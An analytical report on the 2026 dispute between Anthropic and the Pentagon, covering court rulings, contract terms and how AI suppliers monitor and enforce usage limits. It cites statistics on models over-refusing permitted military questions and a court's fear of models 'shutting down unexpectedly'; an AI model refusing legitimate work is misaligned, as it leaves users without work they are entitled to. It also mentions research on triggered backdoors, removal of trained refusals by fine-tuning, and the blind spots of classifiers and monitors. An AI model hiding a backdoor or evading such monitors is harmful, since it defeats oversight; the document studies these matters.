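Most of Anthropic's competitors accepted some version of the term. According to press reports, xAI agreed to it for classified systems in February, with no published exceptions. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" the same month but added clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those clauses rely heavily on existing law.

The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to allow its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. The agreement reportedly said that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, so Google could cite that statement to object to a misuse but would have little power to stop it.

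The Pentagon has disclosed very little about its terms with the eight companies on its classified networks, so some of them may have negotiated exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

### The talks with Anthropic and the raid on Venezuela

Anthropic had supplied the military on its own terms since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

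In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Michael later testified that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and the early exchange did lasting damage.

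On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the operation. Claude's role in the raid is not public.

According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports connected the remark with the Venezuela raid. The Pentagon's records don't show whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the job, if the job was legal, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the final break that Anthropic had no objection to it.

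A supplier with limits in its contract sometimes has to ask questions, or it will never learn whether the customer is keeping to those limits. Still, a general could reasonably dislike a supplier asking about a secret raid.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and exclude the company from defense contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to fill government orders, and force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats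 are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the department to use and the second that the department needs it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

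The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Either the remaining disagreement was small, or Michael didn't regard Anthropic as the saboteur his memo described, or both.

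Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic filed two cases, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law on supply-chain risk. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

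Lin's free-speech finding rests largely on what officials wrote at the time. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern. During that time the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

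The technical case against Anthropic also weakened. Michael had warned that the company might switch Claude off or change the model's behavior during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it can't alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it. The government offered nothing to contradict this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

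That worry has some basis. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and badly when it sees a particular trigger, and Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for testing. But as Lin pointed out, many other suppliers could also slip something into an update. The government's only evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so was that the company had argued in public.

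Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. It told Congress that no less intrusive measure would be enough but never discussed any. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

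Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or to accept Anthropic's terms. She wrote that it remained free to choose its suppliers.

### The appeals court's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

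Their case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design, operation or maintenance, so as to spy through it or "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function.

Anthropic had plainly not sabotaged anything, so the Pentagon's case depended on the word "manipulate". The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Under this reading, a supplier can count as manipulating its product even if it acts openly and for reasons it considers good. The text gives this reading some support, since "maliciously" describes only the introduction of unwanted functions.

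Retraining a model can then count as manipulation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and training is part of how it designs the product. If the next version refuses something the Pentagon needs, Anthropic has changed the design in a way that denies the Pentagon a function. Anthropic can't alter the copy the Pentagon already has, but the argument still applies because the Pentagon will want newer versions.

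Katsas also relied on past events, writing that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing government tasks "on more than one occasion" and that the argument over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

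Lin had examined one case of such refusals and found it less alarming. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one Anthropic makes for government, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is decent evidence that trained refusals can hinder a government's work, but it gives only weak support to the claim that the Pentagon's version would fail in combat.

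The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. The distinction is sound in principle. A city may reject a caterer who won't work on Sundays, even if the caterer has also written a newspaper column against Sunday work. The distinction is harder to apply when the officials' own account of the risk includes complaints about the company's speech.

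On due process, Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 act normally requires advance notice but lets an agency delay it for urgent national security reasons.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. Rao had described AI as "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing.

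A good textual argument supports Henderson. Sabotage, introducing malicious functions and stealing data are all acts of a spy or a criminal, so a reader would expect "otherwise manipulate" to cover more acts of that kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's records describe different threats from the ones the judges had in mind.

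The majority's reading is also broad enough to cover nearly every commercial language model, because nearly all have trained refusals, including those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might make them a risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the concern is fair. The act still requires an agency to determine that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Those conditions protect other suppliers only if judges check the agency's reasons.

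### How two courts could disagree

Part of the explanation is that Congress wrote the two laws differently.

| | Law in the California case | Law in the D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
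| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

Lin could hold that an American company arguing openly about a contract is not an adversary trying to subvert anything. Katsas didn't have to call Anthropic an adversary, because the newer law covers "any person". Congress chose that wording years after it had written "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. This is probably the best answer to Henderson, though it doesn't settle what "manipulate" means.

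The wording doesn't explain the disagreement over free speech, because both courts apply the same First Amendment. Lin reviewed more of the government's conduct, including Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor. Those measures are much harder to explain as a dispute over a contract term. But she also found the formal designation retaliatory, and the two courts disagree on that point.

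The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and boycott.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility.

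A week later, 17 former officials from administrations of both parties, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, filed a brief supporting a rehearing. According to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026), they argued that the ruling would govern every defense contractor because no other court can review designations under this law. They also complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully.

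In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The request for full-court review was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December.

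### The Pentagon's case for deciding alone

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut a budget, but the public can't vote out Amodei. Other companies could also set limits that people who like Anthropic's two would oppose. For example, a company that earns much of its money in China might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan.

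This is a strong reason for the government to control what the military does, but a weaker one for it to control what a company sells. An army that can't use Claude for a task can use a competitor's model or build its own. The argument would be stronger if only two or three companies made capable models and all of them refused, because those companies would then be making defense policy. But eight other companies supply the classified networks, so the Pentagon loses a good product when Anthropic refuses but can still act.

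The other argument concerns combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, points to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer's institute backs the Trump administration, and he filed a brief for its side, but his concern is understandable, since a commander shouldn't discover during an attack that the software won't help.

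But a model's refusals come from its training, not from a contract clause, so it can refuse a lawful request even under a contract for "any lawful use". Lin found that Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon would protect commanders better by testing how often a model refuses realistic military requests and requiring the supplier to fix the failures before deployment. It could also agree on exceptions in advance, so that nobody has to call Anthropic to ask for one.

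### The supplier's case for keeping limits

The simplest argument for Anthropic is that people may refuse to sell their work. Pacifist printers don't have to print recruitment posters. The Pentagon is also free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If Hegseth had accepted that offer and done nothing more, both sides would have kept their freedom to choose. The threat to compel supply directly endangered Anthropic's freedom to refuse, and the boycott would have made refusing ruinous. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

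Anthropic's argument about unreliable technology supports only one of its limits well, the one on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argues that current models make too many mistakes for that job. Such a limit is like a crane manufacturer's maximum load, which nobody considers an attempt to run the building site. The Pentagon has its own testers and knows the battlefield better than Anthropic does, but Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, so a sensible contract would require both to agree before Claude is used in such weapons.

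The main danger with surveillance is that a model would be good at it, though Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On this issue, the company relies on Amodei's argument that the law has not caught up with AI.

As this argument shows, the main weakness of "any lawful use" as a rule is that it treats practices Congress considered and allowed the same as practices that are lawful only because nobody thought to ban them. A supplier that forbids the first kind is second-guessing elected lawmakers, but Congress has made no decision about the second. The Pentagon also writes some of the rules itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons. It can rewrite those rules, so its promise to obey them is weak, though the promise has some value because rewriting them takes time and attracts attention.

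The rule is easier to enforce than a supplier's limits in one respect. Military lawyers and inspectors can see what happens on a classified network, and some can stop it, although they work for the customer.

### Bills that would write limits into law

If Congress closed some of the gaps in the law, "any lawful use" would protect people better. A statutory ban would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, xAI's Grok or another model. It would also address the complaint that a software company is making policy.

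The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft, which includes rules on human supervision of autonomous weapons, would be a start. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

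In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a narrower bill on purchased data, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying from data brokers what they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended. As of early December 2026, neither Slotkin's bill nor the limits in the Senate draft appear to have become law.

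## How the limits are enforced

To enforce a limit that the Pentagon has agreed to, an AI company must be able to detect violations and respond to them. It can monitor traffic on its own servers, train its models to refuse certain requests, send staff to work alongside the customer, keep its models off drones, close an account or end a contract. These tools work fairly well with a start-up but much less well with a military that has a classified network.

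### Closing accounts and ending contracts

On its own service, a developer can usually see what customers ask and who pays, and it can close an account within minutes. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, including some that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Corporate records often show who a customer is, but it is harder to tell how the customer intends to use an answer.

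A lab has no account to close if the customer gets its model through another company. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud while OpenAI still banned military use.

Ending a contract is a bigger step, and the company needs evidence that the customer broke the terms. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement over a violation, though it doesn't expect one. Vague terms make a violation hard to prove. In earlier drafts for Anthropic, the Pentagon softened its promises with phrases like "as appropriate", according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. A clause that permits any lawful purpose has a similar problem. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that a use that is only arguably illegal doesn't breach such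 a clause, and that few national security practices are definitely illegal because courts have decided few cases about them.

Leaving also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Almost a month into that period, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the military was still using it extensively in the war with Iran. In that case the customer was leaving, but a company that withdrew in the middle of a war would face the same practical difficulties, and the Pentagon would accuse it of endangering troops. A threat to leave has little effect if the customer can easily switch to a competitor, and few executives would want to carry it out if the customer can't.

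### Monitoring and trained refusals

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests with classifiers, which are programs that label text as, for example, a likely attempt to build a weapon. The developer can then block a flagged request or have an employee review it. Classifiers are good at identifying the subject of a request, but they can't detect what happens to the answer afterwards.

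Anthropic can't see the prompts on the Pentagon's classified systems, so it could not have caught the Pentagon breaking Anthropic's two limits unless somebody told it. It also could not have responded by changing Claude on its own, because updates need the approval of the government and the cloud provider, according to a court filing described in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

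Trained refusals are part of the model, so they still work where the developer cannot see how the model is used. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 31 public models refused 221 military questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, which soldiers might realistically ask and a model was likely to treat as unsafe. The table gives some of the results in percent. Most of the remaining replies were evasive or blank.

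| Model | Developer | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 25.8 | 66.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 45.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 60.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 95.2 | 4.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 98.2 | 1.8 |

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and benefits if ordinary models seem to refuse too much. They chose questions likely to trigger refusals, so the rates don't show how often a model refuses everyday military requests. The companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and their government versions may behave differently.

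Even so, the ranking doesn't follow the companies' policies. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic over its limits, yet Anthropic's two models answered roughly ten times as many questions as the one from OpenAI, which had accepted "all lawful purposes". The likely reason is that models learn to avoid violent subjects, whoever is asking. A sergeant who wants to protect a base from terrorists may have to ask how terrorists attack bases, and a model may refuse. But a request to summarize one person's travel records looks like office work. Such refusals can hinder soldiers without enforcing a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

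By contrast, models rarely refuse questions about military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 percent. The researchers had checked the questions by hand to avoid violent content, which probably explains much of the difference. The few refusals tended to be on important questions, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

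Refusals also offer little protection once a customer has the model's weights. EdgeRunner altered a military version of an open-weight OpenAI model, and the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered rose from 3 percent to almost 70 percent. Its performance on other military tasks barely fell.

### Cleared staff

A company can also send its own staff. OpenAI's agreement provides for security-cleared engineers to help the government and for cleared safety researchers to be "in the loop". In a memo to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted these researchers to track how the military used its models and advise on risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

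Someone who sits with the analysts can learn things that no filter detects, such as whether officers study a list of proposed targets or approve it unread. But the Pentagon decides which programs an outsider may see, even one with a clearance. An engineer who notices a violation may be unable to describe it to a manager without the same clearance. A colonel can also ignore an adviser's warning that a use breaks the contract.

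### Keeping models off devices

An army that installs a model on a drone's computer can use it without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI therefore supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps its models off "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones and vehicles. It also runs what it calls a safety stack, which consists of filters, monitors and trained refusals. OpenAI claims that this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It also claims that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

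The claim about weapons is partly right. Jamming often cuts drones off from their operators, and a drone that needs a data center to choose its target is useless once it loses the signal. A ship's gun firing at an incoming missile has no time to wait for a remote answer either.

A model that runs remotely can still choose targets. Suppose a scout drone sends pictures of a valley to a data center. An OpenAI model there picks out six trucks and sends each truck's position to an armed drone, which flies there using its own simple software. If no officer reviews the choices, the drones and the model together make up a fully autonomous weapon, even though none of the drones carries OpenAI's software.

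Anthropic made this objection when it considered a similar arrangement. Hvylya's *A gradient not a wall*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic, says the company found the line between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". The networks that coordinate drones can include data centers, and armed forces will want to keep their drones connected to the most capable models. Anthropic rejected the arrangement, and OpenAI accepted a very similar one hours later.

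Cloud-only delivery is still useful because OpenAI can withdraw the model and runs every request through its filters. It also rules out weapons that have to run the model on board, but not the case of the six trucks.

### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits

In the valley, a filter could flag a request to assign targets to drones, but it couldn't detect whether an officer then spent ten minutes reviewing the list or none. The contract clause on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, and a filter can't determine that from a prompt. A filter also can't determine from a table of phone locations whether a judge approved the search.

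OpenAI's position is better on mass surveillance, because mass surveillance involves so many requests. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post that defends the deal, argues that a safety stack doesn't have to be perfect to prevent surveillance on that scale. A filter that noticed only one profile in a hundred would miss most investigations of a single person, but it would raise 10,000 alarms if an agency profiled a million people.

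OpenAI would then need the right to act on the alarms. A critic of the post objected to technical safeguards with no legal backing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the exact wording mattered so much in the negotiations because both sides believed an "all legal use" clause would legally bar a supplier from designing its safety stack to refuse requests that were lawful and otherwise safe. OpenAI's contract permits lawful uses that are also consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which gives the company an argument for blocking some of them. The Pentagon could answer that a filter that stops lawful intelligence work is not a safety protocol.

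The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic in September makes OpenAI's position more awkward. If a supplier can "manipulate" its product by training the next version to refuse more, it can arguably also do so by updating a filter. The Pentagon said in court filings that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude on their own. Yet OpenAI presents its power to run and update classifiers as a selling point. Either the Pentagon has accepted a kind of control from OpenAI that it would not tolerate from Anthropic, or OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests.

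OpenAI claims less visibility in its principles of July 2026, which refer to work in "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". This phrase may not describe the Pentagon contract, because the principles cover many governments. But classified military work is an obvious example of such an environment, and OpenAI can't independently verify work it can't see. The contract's section on system oversight might settle whether OpenAI's visibility is limited there, but the government blacked out that section before releasing the contract.

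### The contracts released in September 2026

Most of the roughly 400 pages that The Intercept obtained concern the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI developers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the agreements in terms of "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The contracts state the military purpose more directly. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses including logistics, intelligence and automated decisions. The Intercept reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

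All four contracts provide for two-way information sharing between the company and the Pentagon. The companies were also to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of their upcoming models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon.

An exchange like this could help a company enforce its limits, since it may learn what the military plans to do with a model early enough to object. But a briefing on plans doesn't show how the military actually uses the model. The exchange also involves the company in the work it is supposed to police. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessments instead. According to The Intercept,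 she also pointed to recent tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks. Khlaaf is right about the conflict, but outside assessors would still need the companies' help, because nobody else knows the unreleased models.

The disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract that the company calls an early draft. According to Biddle, a separate document signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft. 凤凰网科技's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) reports that Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, later said the wording was not in any contract now in force. His statement does not rule out an earlier contract that contained it, but OpenAI says it never agreed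 to such wording.

An army has good reason to want a model that answers a medic's question about nerve gas, and the public version of GPT-5.2 refused nearly everything the veterans asked. But refusals are one layer of the safety stack that OpenAI's promises depend on. If the Pentagon wants fewer refusals, it and OpenAI need to agree on which ones should stay, which a request for "minimal" refusals doesn't specify.

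### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A review for the company, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

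Microsoft ordered a second review. It had promised not to read its customers' data, so the reviewers examined its own business records, such as financial statements and messages between staff. The records supported parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain services for a unit of the ministry.

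Microsoft's decision is one of the few known cases in which a large American technology company cut off part of a friendly military for breaking its terms. It could do so because the data was on its own servers. But it acted only after journalists, using leaked documents and sources inside both organizations, had told it where to look. Microsoft also could not make anyone delete the recorded calls. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data center within days of the first article, before the cutoff, and planned to take them to Amazon's cloud.

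### Llama and DeepSeek in the Chinese military

The military use of Llama became known because the researchers published their work. In November 2024, Reuters reported on papers by Chinese scientists, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, who had adapted an early Llama model into a chatbot called ChatBIT. They meant it to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions.

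Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy, but it could do little else. It couldn't switch off a downloaded copy, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would have been hopeless. The harm may have been small, since the team had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". But Meta couldn't have stopped the military from using ChatBIT even if it had been excellent, and it might never have heard of a team that kept its work secret.

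Evidence about DeepSeek also comes mostly from public records. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and purchasing notices and found that Chinese military bodies and arms makers were using or seeking DeepSeek's models. State-owned Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could drive itself on combat support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Both claims are promotional, and purchasing notices show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses.

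These uses may not break DeepSeek's terms, which now ban military use only for its older models. Even for those models, DeepSeek is unlikely to sue its own country's army, and it might not want to. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. If that is true, the company had no limit to enforce.

### Audits, inspectors and courts

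Suppliers see so little on classified networks that enforcement depends heavily on people who are allowed to look. OpenAI accepts this in its July principles, saying that high-risk uses should be open to government oversight officials with the authority, expertise and access to examine them, and that audit logs and misuse classifiers may help. A log is useful only if it records the information needed to tell whether a limit was followed. For a limit on autonomous weapons, it would have to show who approved each target, when, and with what information, which a list of prompts alone would not show.

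The Pentagon also has fewer people to do the checking, having cut its operational testing office by about half in 2025. Khlaaf said in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that tests and risk assessments normally take much longer than the schedule of the four AI contracts allowed. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that the companies are gaining influence over how the military tests and oversees products they profit from.

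The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, is better placed than any supplier to check whether the limits are followed. The office has investigators with security clearances and can demand documents. It also gives a company's engineer who has a clearance a lawful place to report a violation, even one the engineer can't discuss with anyone at the company. But the inspector general can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or war plans, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The inspector general's independence is also less secure than it was, since President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies.

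Courts can do more, but only if somebody brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the surveillance of foreigners' messages because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't prove that the government would intercept their own. People profiled in a secret database would have the same trouble. A supplier knows more and can sue, as Anthropic did. Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) protected the company from retaliation but did not establish how the Pentagon had used Claude.

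Congress and the public have had even less information. The University of Oxford points out that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in a hurry, in private and without congressional oversight. According to The Intercept (2026), Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, first promised to explain the terms more fully and then told a critic that she was not "obligated to share contract language".

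### OpenAI's case law

OpenAI also plans to check itself by having its reviewers build up precedents. For example, if they approve translation software for one ministry because an officer checks every translation, the next ministry should have to meet the same condition. Employees could then cite an earlier decision when the company is tempted by a contract, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than a general principle.

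Unlike a common-law court, OpenAI's review process has nobody to argue the other side and no appeal. The sales team has strong reasons to argue for a project, but the people the project might harm take no part in the review. The company could appoint an employee to argue against each project. Judges also hear evidence about what happened, whereas OpenAI's reviewers mostly decide before a project begins. If the company then can't see how the customer uses the model, a bad decision may stand as a precedent because nobody learned that it went wrong.

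OpenAI could publish its decisions on unclassified defense projects without naming the customers, as the US tax authority does with its rulings on individual taxpayers. Each entry would describe the type of customer, the request, the conditions and the outcome. Outsiders could then see whether the company treats similar customers alike, although they would still have to take its word on classified projects.

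## Eight projects judged under six rules

To make the rules easier to compare, the table below applies all six to the same eight projects. The rules are: TU Darmstadt's civil clause, read together with its checklist notes; Stanford's openness rule; Google's 2018 list of applications it would not pursue; Anthropic's public usage policy of November 2026, without the terms it negotiates with governments; OpenAI's principles of July 2026; and a rule that permits any lawful use.

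The customer is always the US armed forces, and the two universities receive each project as a research contract. The intercepted messages, the drone video, the strike list and the technical details of the swarm and the missile defense are classified. The Air Force's repair records are unclassified, but the Air Force may restrict who sees them. Some drones in the swarm carry weapons. An officer says what the drones should do, and the software turns the officer's words into commands. The Navy lets its researchers publish everything.

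"Permitted" means that nothing in the wording rules the project out, although a company or university could still decline it. "Unclear" means that two careful reviewers could defend opposite answers, or that the answer depends on a fact not given here.

| Project | TU Darmstadt | Stanford | Google, 2018 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting spare-part needs for an air force | Forbidden | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
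| Translating intercepted foreign messages | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Labeling objects in drone video | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ranking a strike list for officers to approve | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Permitted |
| Turning spoken orders into drone-swarm commands | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Permitted |
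| Intercepting missiles automatically | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Combining purchased location records of residents | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publishable, navy-funded research on navigation without satellites | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Number of unclear verdicts** | **4** | **2** | **4** | **1** | **3** | **1** |

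No project gets the same verdict under all six rules. The location records project is the only one that no rule clearly permits, and the navigation research is the only one that no rule clearly forbids. OpenAI's principles don't flatly forbid any of the eight.

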